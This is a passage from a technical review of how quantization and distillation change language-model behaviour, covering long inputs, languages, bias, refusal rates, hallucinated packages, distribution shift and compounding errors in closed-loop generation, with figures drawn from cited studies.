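The original model also gets worse as the input grows, so testers need to compare both models at each length. On another collection of long-text tasks, the same compression lowered scores by only 2.9 points. The new method in *D-Quant* uses about as many bits as KIVI and loses 0.8 points on average across all lengths of the search tasks, so even very low precision does not have to cause a large loss on long inputs.

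*BPDQ* (2026) reports a similar pattern for compressed weights. At 3 or 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B performed almost as well as the original on most long-input tasks under every method tested. At 2 bits, its score for finding the right passage fell to 5% with GPTQ, but was 54% with the paper's own method.

### Languages other than English

In Mekala and colleagues' search task, 4-bit methods lowered English scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points. With bitsandbytes, scores fell by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. An English-only test would have missed most of this damage. With AWQ, however, scores fell most in low-resource languages (4.7 points), and there was no consistent difference between Latin and other scripts. At 8 bits, the changes in every language group were between −1.3 and +1.9 points.

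Small models at low precision seem especially vulnerable. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found that for models with under 4 billion weights, 3-bit GPTQ raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested 4-bit versions of newer small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families in eight languages. Some models failed to produce usable answers in certain languages, while some subject areas showed no clear loss.

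### Stereotypes

Many studies of bias use BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models 12,148 of these questions, five times each. They then took the questions to which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer and counted how many got that answer at least once after quantization. In the table, the second figure in each cell is the rise in perplexity.

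| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% / +0.05% | 2.2% / +4.0% | 6.0% / +27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% / +0.05% | 5.6% / +2.8% | 17.7% / +10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% / −0.2% | 3.4% / +10.5% | 21.1% / +83.3% |

Perplexity rose at 3 bits, but it predicted bias poorly. It rose least in Mistral-7B, which gave new stereotyped answers on nearly three times the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B did.

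The way Rath and Maliakkal selected questions exaggerates the harm. A question that starts with no stereotyped answers can only get worse, so any random variation counts as new bias. A second set of answers from the original model would show how much of the change is due to chance. The totals do not have this problem, and they also worsened at 3 bits. Stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% of all answers, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

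Other evidence suggests little harm at moderate precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked quantized versions of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, the models usually challenged or corrected the stereotype, or declined to continue (86% of answers for Qwen and 63% for Gemma). In versions with at least 4.0 bits per weight, these shares changed by −1.1 to +4.4 percentage points. They fell by 25 to 54 points in the four versions with 2.8 bits or fewer, one of which was a separately trained 1-bit model.

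Ferrara measured the model files and found that two versions labelled "3-bit" used 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. Different uses of the label may explain some of the disagreement with Rath and Maliakkal, although Ferrara's models were also larger and newer. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits. He also notes that finding no change of 3 points or more does not prove that the models are equivalent.

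Short tests can also miss a failure completely. Ferrara's 2.79-bit version of Qwen passed every multiple-choice and refusal check, but when asked to continue an article, it repeated the opening in 26% of its answers.

A fall in measured bias can be misleading too. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested 50 quantized versions of small and medium-sized models on BBQ, including questions that the text does answer. Biased answers became less common in 26 versions, but 20 of these also chose "unknown" more often when the text gave the answer. In the most extreme case, accuracy barely moved (43.3% to 42.9%), while biased answers fell by 15 points and unnecessary "unknown" answers rose by 16. Bias changed in the same direction under all five prompt wordings in only 14 of the 50 versions.

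The effects of quantization on different groups can cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized models with their originals. In the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers to BBQ questions about short people fell by 10.3 points, and those about men rose by 7. Across all models, biased answers fell by only 1.1 points for short people and rose by only 1.6 for men.

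### Refusals and invented packages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the usual quality scores do not measure whether a compressed model still does so. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights in several quantized formats. In nine cases, a measure of text quality rose or fell by less than 2 points, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. In GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, refusals changed by less than 3 points in versions with 5 bits or more.

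Ferrara's larger models, also in GGUF, still performed well after quantization. Qwen refused at least 98% of harmful requests even at 2.79 bits. The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than its precision does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five uncompressed models refused between 10% and 75% of harmful medical requests, and that range was wider than any change quantization caused. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that most quantization methods make models less safe in Korean and Arabic.

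Models that write code can also fail by recommending software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen models of five sizes for commands to install packages for the programming language Go. On tasks based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the smallest model invented 41% of the packages it recommended at full precision, 43% at 8 bits and 96% at 4 bits.

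At 4 bits, the 7-billion-weight model named far fewer packages, and the number of real ones fell from about 2,760 to 1,490. Its share of invented packages also fell, from 34% to 10%, so the model seemed to improve. On another set of prompts, that share rose from 51% at 8 bits to 60% at 4. Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its web address did not respond, so they may have counted some real packages as invented.

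### Building a rare-case test

These results suggest which slices to choose before testing: the languages and input lengths that users need, the groups of people they ask about, requests the model should refuse, and questions the text does not answer. A slice is most informative if the original model does well on it, since otherwise the smaller model has little accuracy to lose. Testers should also count refusals, "unknown" answers and outputs that repeat the prompt separately, because otherwise a model that stops answering may look safer or less biased.

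The next step is to oversample, which means including more items from each slice than a random sample would contain. Suppose that 1% of the messages to a customer-service assistant are in Portuguese. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 10, so a single answer changes the measured accuracy in Portuguese by 10 points. Testers could instead collect 300 Portuguese messages and score them separately. If accuracy on them falls from 80% to 60% and nothing else changes, the report should give both the 20-point loss in the worst slice and the average loss. The average must weight Portuguese messages by their true 1% share, which gives a loss of 0.2 points. Pooling the 300 messages with 1,000 others would give 4.6 points.

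No list of slices will be complete, and a rare case can be as small as the single camera frame that crashed one quantized robot policy. To find new slices, testers can run both models on a large set of unlabelled inputs and read the items on which they disagree, much as Hooker and colleagues did. Inputs on which the original model was unsure are a good place to start, because Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. If many of the disagreements involve dates, for example, testers can collect new questions about dates and compare the models on those.

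### When the worst slice is bad luck

With enough slices, one will look bad even if compression did no harm. Suppose 20 slices have 100 items each, and compression flips 10% of the answers, with gains and losses equally likely. The change in a slice's accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.10 / 100), or about 3.2 points. On average, the worst of the 20 slices will appear to lose about 6 points. If we test each slice at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

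The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of slices, so a loss on any of the 20 would have to be significant at 0.25%. Another option is to retest the worst slice on new items, where a loss that was due to chance will usually shrink or disappear.

Chance cannot explain the main result of Hooker and colleagues. At the 5% level, their test should flag about 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories by chance. It flagged 58 after the switch to 16-bit numbers, but 637 after 90% of the weights were pruned.

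The evidence on social bias is weaker. Hua and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by randomly swapping the paired answers of the original and quantized models. Of the changes in overall bias scores, 17.8% were statistically significant, and 11.4% were still significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some of the changes therefore look real, but the largest ones for individual groups, a fall of 14.1 points and a rise of 18.6, are the extremes of many comparisons, so they probably overstate the typical effect.

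In a borderline result from Ferrara, the 2.79-bit version of Qwen, when it did continue the article, endorsed the stereotype 3.5 points more often than the original. After correction for multiple tests, this increase was significant with one AI judge (p = 0.02) but not with the other (p = 0.09). The increase shrank to 2.3 points when Ferrara generated the answers again with the software version used for the original model.

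## Compressed and distilled models on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on photographs may have to recognize drawings, and a model trained on short arithmetic problems may be given long ones. Most models do worse under such distribution shifts, compressed or not, so a test has to separate the drop in performance caused by compression from the drop the original model would also show.

### Measuring the extra loss

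Testers run both models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and record how far each model's accuracy drops. Then

extra loss = compressed model's drop − original model's drop

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Compressed | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| Gap between them | 2 points | 8 points | 6 points |

On the same unfamiliar inputs, the compressed model's score drops by 18 points and the original's by 12, so compression accounts for only 6 points of the drop. A test of the compressed model alone would show only the 18-point drop.

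Because the extra loss combines four measured accuracies, it is less certain than any one of them. Suppose each test has 1,000 items, and 10% of the answers flip on the familiar test and 16% on the unfamiliar one. The 95% interval for the extra loss then runs from about 2.9 to 9.1 points.

For a distilled student, the original model used as a baseline is the teacher. A second useful baseline is a model of the student's size trained on the same data without a teacher. If that model does just as badly as the student on unfamiliar inputs, the cause is probably the student's size or its data rather than distillation.

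### Why a student can match its teacher only on familiar inputs

Distillation penalizes the student for differing from the teacher on the training inputs, but nothing directly limits what the student does with other inputs. If every waterbird in the training photographs is on water and every landbird is on land, a student that classifies by the bird and a student that classifies by the background could both match an accurate teacher perfectly on those photographs.

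| Photograph | In the training data? | Student that looks at the bird | Student that looks at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Yes | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Landbird on land | Yes | Landbird | Landbird |
| Waterbird on land | No | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | No | Landbird | Waterbird |

The second student has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

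Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, ran this experiment with real photographs. (Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input the same.) They also explain why a better teacher is not enough, by splitting the student's error into two parts:

unfamiliar error − training error = (familiar error − training error) + (unfamiliar error − familiar error)

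The training error is measured against the teacher's predictions, and the other errors are measured against the correct answers. A more accurate teacher can shrink the first part. The second part depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones.

Quantized and pruned models keep many or all of the original's weights, so they start out with much of its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. If engineers then repair a pruned model by distillation, as Khan and Tiwari did with Laya, its behaviour on those inputs can still diverge from the original's.

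### Image classifiers

Popp and colleagues used a large teacher model trained on a huge collection of images, and gave a small student model only a few hundred. In the first dataset, of bird photographs, the background always matched the bird. In the second, for classifying celebrities as male or female, all the women were young and blond, and all the men were older and not blond. The third showed six sports, and its test photographs came from new places.

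| Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, average | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Faces, worst group | 91.9% | 53.4% |
| Birds, average | 96.9% | 56.5% |
| Birds, worst group | 93.8% | 13.0% |
| Sports in new places | 95.7% | 37.7% |

On faces, the student's average accuracy looks respectable, but its accuracy on the worst group is 40.5 points lower, compared with a gap of 7.1 points for the teacher. Groups missing from the student's training data accounted for 96% of the disagreements between teacher and student on faces and 94% on birds.

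The teacher's error rate rose from 1.0% to 8.1% and the student's from 6.0% to 46.6%. Both grew about eightfold, so the student's errors increased no more than the teacher's in proportion, but they increased by 40.6 percentage points compared with the teacher's 7.1. Percentage points are usually the better scale for deciding whether to use a model, since they count the additional wrong answers.

Distillation does not seem to have caused the damage. A student trained on the correct labels without a teacher scored 57.8% on the worst group of faces and 38.4% on sports, similar to the distilled student's scores. Both students learned the shortcut from the few training photographs, and the teacher's answers to those photographs could not correct it.

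Training the student on more varied images improved its accuracy. The paper's method, ConfiG, generates pictures on which the teacher is confident and the student is not, such as a young man with blond hair. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of faces to 88.2%. A much simpler technique, blending pairs of training images and using stronger random crops and flips, raised it to 74.4%. On sports images, the simpler technique reached 61.7%, compared with 58.7% for ConfiG alone.

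In *ShiftKD*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found much smaller losses when they benchmarked more than 30 methods, including 16 distillation methods. In some datasets, the student trained on several styles of picture and was tested on recognizing objects in another. Averaged over five datasets, the teacher got 57.8% of the unfamiliar images right, a small network trained without a teacher got 53.8%, and a student distilled in the standard way got 56.3%. Distillation recovered 2.5 of the 4 points lost by using a smaller network. The student was 1.5 points behind the teacher, so unless it did better than the teacher on familiar images, its accuracy fell at most 1.5 points more than the teacher's on unfamiliar ones.

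None of the 15 more elaborate distillation methods beat the standard one on average, and three did worse than training the student without a teacher. Some of these methods make the student copy the teacher's internal values as well as its answers. In one test, copying the values from any one of the first three groups of layers lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, while copying those from the last group raised it by 1 point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers pass on low-level features that become unreliable when inputs differ from the training data.

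On one dataset, the teacher had learned nothing that would help its students on the test. The task was to sort handwritten digits into two classes. Colour predicted the class well in the training images but usually indicated the wrong class in the test images. Guessing would have scored 50%, but the teacher scored 12% and the students 10–13%.

### Language models on new datasets and reworked questions

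Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, tested students on datasets other than their training data. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", a common label for unfamiliar data.) These are the results of standard distillation for a small model, DeBERTa-v3-xsmall. The first two tasks are scored by accuracy and the last two by F1, which combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

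| Task | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 92.7 | 91.4 (businesses), 87.3 (products) |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 82.0 | 78.3 (image captions), 52.3 (pairs that defeat word-matching) |
| Finding names | 92.2 | 79.0 (mixed genres), 47.8 (new and unusual names) |
| Finding answers in a text | 70.6 | 39.5 (news), 28.2 (search queries) |

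The drops range from 1 to 44 points, so a single "robustness" figure for a student would be uninformative. Attributing the largest drops to distillation would also require comparing the students with their teachers. Kannangara and Dutta report that the gap between teacher and student widens under shift, but their main results cover only students. They also cite *ShiftKD* as evidence of substantial degradation, although its standard distilled student beat a student trained without a teacher on all five datasets.

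One of their experiments shows how a drop can be misleading. They had another model write five rewordings of each training example and distilled the student on these as well. The student's score on search queries rose from 28.2 to 51.9, and its drop disappeared. But its score on familiar questions fell from 70.6 to 51.5, which accounts for almost half of the change in the drop. Any report of an extra loss should therefore include the four scores used to calculate it.

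In *Probing to Refine*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write variants of test questions. Some variants asked for a justification or changed a premise, and others reversed the problem. For example, someone who understands that 5 − 2 = 3 should also be able to work out that a person who gave away 2 apples and has 3 left started with 5. Tan and colleagues say that distilled models often solve the first problem but fail on its reverse. They compared Gemini with smaller distilled models on the original and rewritten questions, and conclude that distillation amplifies failures to generalize.

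This comparison can't support so strong a conclusion. Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Reversed problems might also be harder for small models however they were trained, so a fair control would be an undistilled model of the same size. The training results are more useful. Tan and colleagues trained student models on such variants and rewarded them for using the whole series of questions. These students beat the best existing distillation methods by 6% on average across 12 datasets.

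### Reasoning models

Developers often use on-policy distillation to pass on the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first studied this with a small model that had learned to solve problems of 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. They made a teacher by giving one copy reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps. A second copy, the student, learned from the teacher on the same problems. They then calculated how much of the teacher's improvement the student had gained:

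share passed on = (student's score − starting score) / (teacher's score − starting score)

The share was 93–96% on problems of 11 to 14 steps, but 76–86% on problems of 15 to 17 steps, which neither model had seen in training. The teacher had learned something that worked on longer problems, and the student picked up only part of it.

The next experiments used Qwen3-8B, which could already solve competition mathematics problems. Each teacher was a copy of it trained with reinforcement learning on one of three sets of mathematics problems. On familiar tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On unfamiliar competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B. The teachers scored 11.4 points below it, so distillation passed on only part of the teachers' loss and did not add to it.

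Some of this loss comes from how Wang and colleagues sorted the tests. They counted a test as familiar if every teacher kept more than 97% of the original score on it, so at least one teacher kept 97% or less on each unfamiliar test.

A stronger teacher gives clearer evidence of an extra loss. Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-8B on the competition problems. After distillation, the student was 0.6 points behind this teacher on familiar tests, but it scored 3.0 points below its own starting score on the unfamiliar ones. It must therefore have been more than 3.0 points behind the teacher there, an extra loss of at least 2.3 points.

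Broader training data removed the loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the school mathematics problems with problems from a more varied collection, the student model beat its starting score on all five tests. The size of the improvement on the two hardest tests is uncertain, because a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, whereas the earlier scores were averages over the attempts. The new problems may also have made the competition problems more familiar.

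In another experiment, they added programming questions and used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for those, to preserve its earlier behaviour. The score on one set of competition problems rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, which was higher than the scores of both the original model and the mathematics teacher. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by only 0.2 points.

A task can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar skills. Wang and colleagues distilled one student from two teachers, one for programming and one for long inputs, and the student improved on separate tests of each skill. On programming questions with long inputs, the student scored 44%, the same as before distillation, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

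Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found much broader transfer in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*. They trained students only on short mathematics problems in English, then tested them on problems in Chinese and on chains of problems in which one answer feeds into the next. When the teacher was made by further training the student's own starting model, the student came close to the teacher's level on both tests. It also came close in programming, although its training included no programming questions.

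Teachers from a different starting model than the student's passed on much less. In one comparison, a 14-billion-weight teacher was clearly more accurate than a 7-billion-weight teacher related to the student, yet it produced a much weaker student, which barely improved on the chained problems. Li and colleagues also compared the 16 most probable next tokens of each student and teacher. The overlap grew during training when the models were related, and stayed flat or shrank when they were not. Related students seem to move towards the teacher's behaviour as a whole, while the others seem mostly to learn to match it on the training questions.

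Distillation can transfer a teacher model's weaknesses, including in subjects the training questions don't cover. One mathematics teacher model was worse at science than its student, and distilling from it lowered the student's science score even when all the training questions were mathematical.

These findings help to explain the losses in the Qwen3 experiments. The teachers made from Qwen3-8B passed on their weakness at competition problems, as the mathematics teacher did with science. Li and colleagues class Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B as unrelated, so their results would predict limited transfer beyond the training questions. Qwen3-8B also had more ability to lose, because it was already good at the unfamiliar problems, while the students in the other study started well below their teachers.

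### When distillation helps

The best evidence that distillation can improve performance on unfamiliar inputs comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tried 24 teachers, from smaller than the student to almost five times its size. The student learned from both the real text and the teacher's predictions:

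penalty = (1 − α) × error on the real next token + α × distance from the teacher

Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and compared the results with the same model trained without a teacher (α = 0). The largest reduction in perplexity was 4.3% on familiar text and 8.9% on 11 other collections, which included news, law, medicine and computer code. One teacher with less than half as many weights as the student made perplexity 0.3% worse on familiar text but 1.6% better on the other collections. Lu and Liu reported the best α for each type of test, which makes small gains look slightly better than they are. They did this for familiar text too, so this choice does not explain why the gains were larger on the other collections.

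Lu and Liu's figures also allow a rough comparison between the student and the teacher used for the 8.9% improvement. They averaged percentage changes over the collections, so the student's perplexities below are estimates.

| Model | Familiar text | Other text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8 billion weights | 8.1 | 10.6 | 31% |
| Student's size, no teacher | 12.2 | 15.7 | 29% |
| Distilled student | about 11.7 | about 14.3 | about 22% |

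The student is still far worse than the teacher on both kinds of text, but its perplexity rises less from one kind to the other. By this measure, distillation reduced the effect of the shift.

More training for the teacher did not always help. When the same large teacher had trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the improvement on other text fell from 8.9% to 7.2%. A teacher of the student's own size, also trained on 300 billion tokens, gave a slightly larger improvement of 7.6%. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a weaker teacher can be more useful if it is closer to the student.

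Pruning can help as well, as it did for the translation models that Ahia and colleagues trained on little data.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A student can be much worse than its teacher on unfamiliar inputs and still be better than it would have been without one. Three results include both comparisons:

| Unfamiliar test | Teacher | Same size, no teacher | Distilled student |
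|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, worst group (Popp and colleagues) | 91.9% | 57.8% | 53.4% |
| Sports in new places (Popp and colleagues) | 95.7% | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| Average of five image datasets (Zhang and colleagues) | 57.8% | 53.8% | 56.3% |

The variety of the training inputs probably explains much of the rest. Distillation did not help on the faces, where a few hundred photographs all supported the same shortcut. It helped in *ShiftKD*, where some datasets had several styles of picture, and in pretraining, where the student was trained on billions of words about many subjects. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, in an experiment where changing a tenth of the training problems turned losses into gains.

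Variety cannot help if the teacher is also wrong, as with the coloured digits. Developers can check this before distillation by testing the teacher on a small labelled sample of the inputs they expect. If it does well, they can add many more such inputs to the student's training data without labelling them, because the teacher supplies the answers. Those inputs are then familiar to the student, so a fair test of distribution shift needs a different kind of input.

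## How a model's outputs change its later inputs

In the tests described so far, testers choose every input. In a closed loop, the model also shapes its own later inputs, as when a driving model's steering changes the next camera image. Luo and colleagues write the input to a software agent at each step as

history = (task, first observation, first action, second observation, …, latest observation)

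Each action and its result become part of this history. If an original model and its compressed version choose different actions at step 3, their inputs differ from step 4 onwards.

### How a small error could grow

The argument that compression is riskier in a closed loop has four steps:

1. A small error changes the model's next input.
2. The new input lies outside the data on which testers measured the model's accuracy.
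3. The model makes more errors there.
4. Those errors lead to even less familiar inputs, so the deviation grows.

Any of these steps may not occur. A model that sorts a fixed set of photographs cannot affect which photograph it receives next. If an agent words a harmless note differently, its later input is still familiar. A driving model trained on data that include cars returning from the edge of the lane may steer as well at the edge as in the centre. Even if it steers a little worse there, it will reduce the deviation if it tends to turn back towards the centre.

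### How fast mistakes can add up

Imitation learning is the study of how to train a model (the learner) to copy an expert's behaviour. Its results apply here if we treat the compressed model as the learner and the original as the expert. Suppose that a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 (no problem) and 1 (complete failure), and that ε is the average share of steps at which the learner's action differs from the expert's. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra cost can grow with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set this limit beside a second one:

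- extra cost ≤ T² × ε, with ε measured in the situations the expert reaches
- extra cost ≤ u × T × ε, with ε measured in the situations the learner itself reaches

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but can be as large as T if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task.

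For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner makes an average of one wrong choice along the expert's route. The first limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the maximum for a 100-step task, so the limit rules out no outcome at this error rate. The second limit is 1 if u = 1 and 5 if u = 5.

The square arises because the number of mistakes and the number of later steps each mistake can spoil both grow with T. The second limit can be derived by starting with the expert in control of every step, then handing steps to the learner one at a time, from the first to the last. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's at that step, so T handovers add at most u × T × ε.

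The two limits use different measurements of ε. A compressed model might disagree with the original on 1% of the original's steps but on 20% of the steps in its own runs. The token flip rate on recorded text gives only the first kind of measurement. To get the second, testers have to run the compressed model and record what the original would do in each situation the compressed model reaches. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects the same information by running the learner and recording the expert's choices in the situations the learner reaches. It then retrains the learner on all the data collected so far.

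### Recovery

Suppose a model on the right path leaves it with probability e at each step, and a model off the path returns with probability r. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, so

share on the path × e = share off the path × r

and the share of time off the path is e / (e + r). The table shows what happens when compression doubles e.

| Chance of returning (r) | Long-run share off the path, e = 0.01 | Same, e = 0.02 | Average steps off the path in the first 100, e = 0.01 | Same, e = 0.02 |
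|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 67% | 29 | 46 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 37 | 58 |

Doubling e adds about two mistakes in every hundred steps if the model recovers easily, but 17 in the first hundred if it rarely recovers. The second row matches a sequence-prediction problem that Ross and colleagues describe, in which a 1% error rate after correct histories leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

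An open-loop test keeps the model on the right path throughout, so it can measure the error rate, e, but not the chance of recovery, r. Two compressed models with e = 0.01 would get the same score on it, even if one had r = 0.5 and spent about 2% of its time off the path while the other had r = 0.1 and spent about 9%. The ratio of time off the path to time on it is e / r, so halving the chance of recovery raises that ratio as much as doubling the error rate.

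In real tasks, r may shrink as a model strays further. What counts as recovery also depends on the task. A driving model has to return to its lane, while a software agent may only need to read an error message and correct its command.

### When imitation avoids the quadratic penalty

Some tasks do reach costs of order T² × ε. However, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary off-policy imitation can avoid the quadratic growth under four conditions:

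- The learner trains on complete expert runs with the logarithmic penalty, −log(probability of the expert's action), which is also the usual penalty for next-token prediction.
- It uses the same weights at every step.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The learner's network is capable of reproducing the expert exactly.

The proof uses ρ, the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a whole run. Until the first departure both models reach the same situations, so ρ is the same whichever is in control. A run without a departure has no extra cost, and a run with one has an extra cost of at most T, so the average extra cost is at most T × ρ. Under the four conditions, the limit on ρ depends on the number of expert runs in the training data but not on their length. If ρ is at most 0.05, the average extra cost is at most 5 for a 100-step task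 and 10 for a 200-step task. With quadratic growth, doubling the task length would quadruple the limit instead of doubling it.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When they scaled penalties to the length of the task, the gap between learner and expert did not grow as the task got longer. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

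Many compressed models do not meet these conditions. Rounding a model's weights involves no training on complete runs, and a small student may be unable to reproduce its teacher. Foster and colleagues showed that when the expert acts partly at random, as language models usually do, the number of training runs a learner needs can still grow with T².

Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied learners that cannot reproduce their target. They found that with next-token prediction, the ratio between the trained learner's error and that of the best learner its network could represent can grow with the length of the sequence. A more robust version of next-token prediction slows this growth, but no objective of the same type can keep it below a rate proportional to length. The favourable result therefore applies best to a student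 with ample capacity. Only a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs feed into its later inputs, can show whether a quantized model's errors grow with length.

### Three meanings of "long horizon"

People say that a model fails at "long horizons" when they may mean any of three things:

- **Independent chances to fail.** With a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, a model completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. At 2%, it completes 13% of the 100-step tasks. The model is no worse at step 100 than at step 1.
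- **Errors that feed on themselves.** The error rate rises after a mistake because the mistake is now part of the input.
- **Long context.** The error rate rises with the amount of text the model has to process, even if all of it is correct, as in the long-input tests by Mekala and colleagues.

Testers can separate the causes by measuring the error rate early and late in a task and by having the original model write some of the histories. The figures below are invented to show the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

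| Cause | Step 5, correct history | Step 100, correct history | Step 100, model's own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that feed on themselves | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Long context | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Without such a test, a lower score on longer tasks is hard to interpret. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest. On document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The longer software tasks were also more complicated, so length may not have caused the fall.

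Khanal and colleagues also argue that errors are not independent, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. The same average error rate can therefore produce very different shares of error-free runs. If a model averages one error per 100 steps and the errors are independent, 37% of 100-step runs contain none. If the same number of errors come in bursts of ten, about 90% of runs contain none, and the rest contain about ten each.

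### Text that feeds back into the model

Text generation is the simplest closed loop, because it needs no outside environment. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

The feedback is easiest to see when a model repeats itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on competition mathematics problems. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, a distilled student with 1.5 billion weights looped in 30% of its answers, while its 32-billion-weight teacher looped in 4%. The student looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

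A small puzzle shows how imperfect imitation can cause this. At a junction with five branches, the teacher takes the correct branch 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. A student that cannot identify the correct branch splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Going back is then its most probable choice, so at temperature 0 the student always goes back, whereas the teacher would always take the correct branch. Small networks that Pipis and colleagues trained on this puzzle solved 5.5% of cases at temperature 0, compared with 20% for guessing a branch.

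In that experiment, the network was stuck, but its chance of going back stayed roughly constant as the loop continued, so earlier errors were not making later ones more likely. When Pipis and colleagues then made one in every 1,000 training examples an endless loop, each repetition made another more likely, and the chance of going back rose towards 100%.

A higher temperature gives the model more chances to leave a loop, which raises r. But it does not teach the student the correct step, and the students' answers were still longer than their teacher's at high temperatures. In one example, the researchers gave the teacher the text a student had written just before its final loop, and the teacher continued without getting stuck.

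### Quantized reasoning models

Reasoning models can produce tens of thousands of tokens for one problem, so small errors have many opportunities to accumulate. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. The best 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average. With 4-bit weights, the smallest model lost 1.4 points and a 32-billion-weight model lost 0.8. With 3-bit weights, the smallest model lost over 10 points and the 32-billion-weight model lost about 3.

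Scores fell more on harder problems. When Liu and colleagues stored weights, activations and the key-value cache in 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost 4.2 points on competition problems but none on school mathematics. The harder problems need longer solutions, so this result fits accumulating errors, but difficulty alone could also explain it. Mild quantization barely changed the length of answers, while aggressive quantization made them longer, especially in the smallest model.

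Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* that reasoning grew longer even in some 4-bit models that kept their accuracy. Each cell in the table shows the change in accuracy, in points, and then the change in reasoning length, both averaged over six tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
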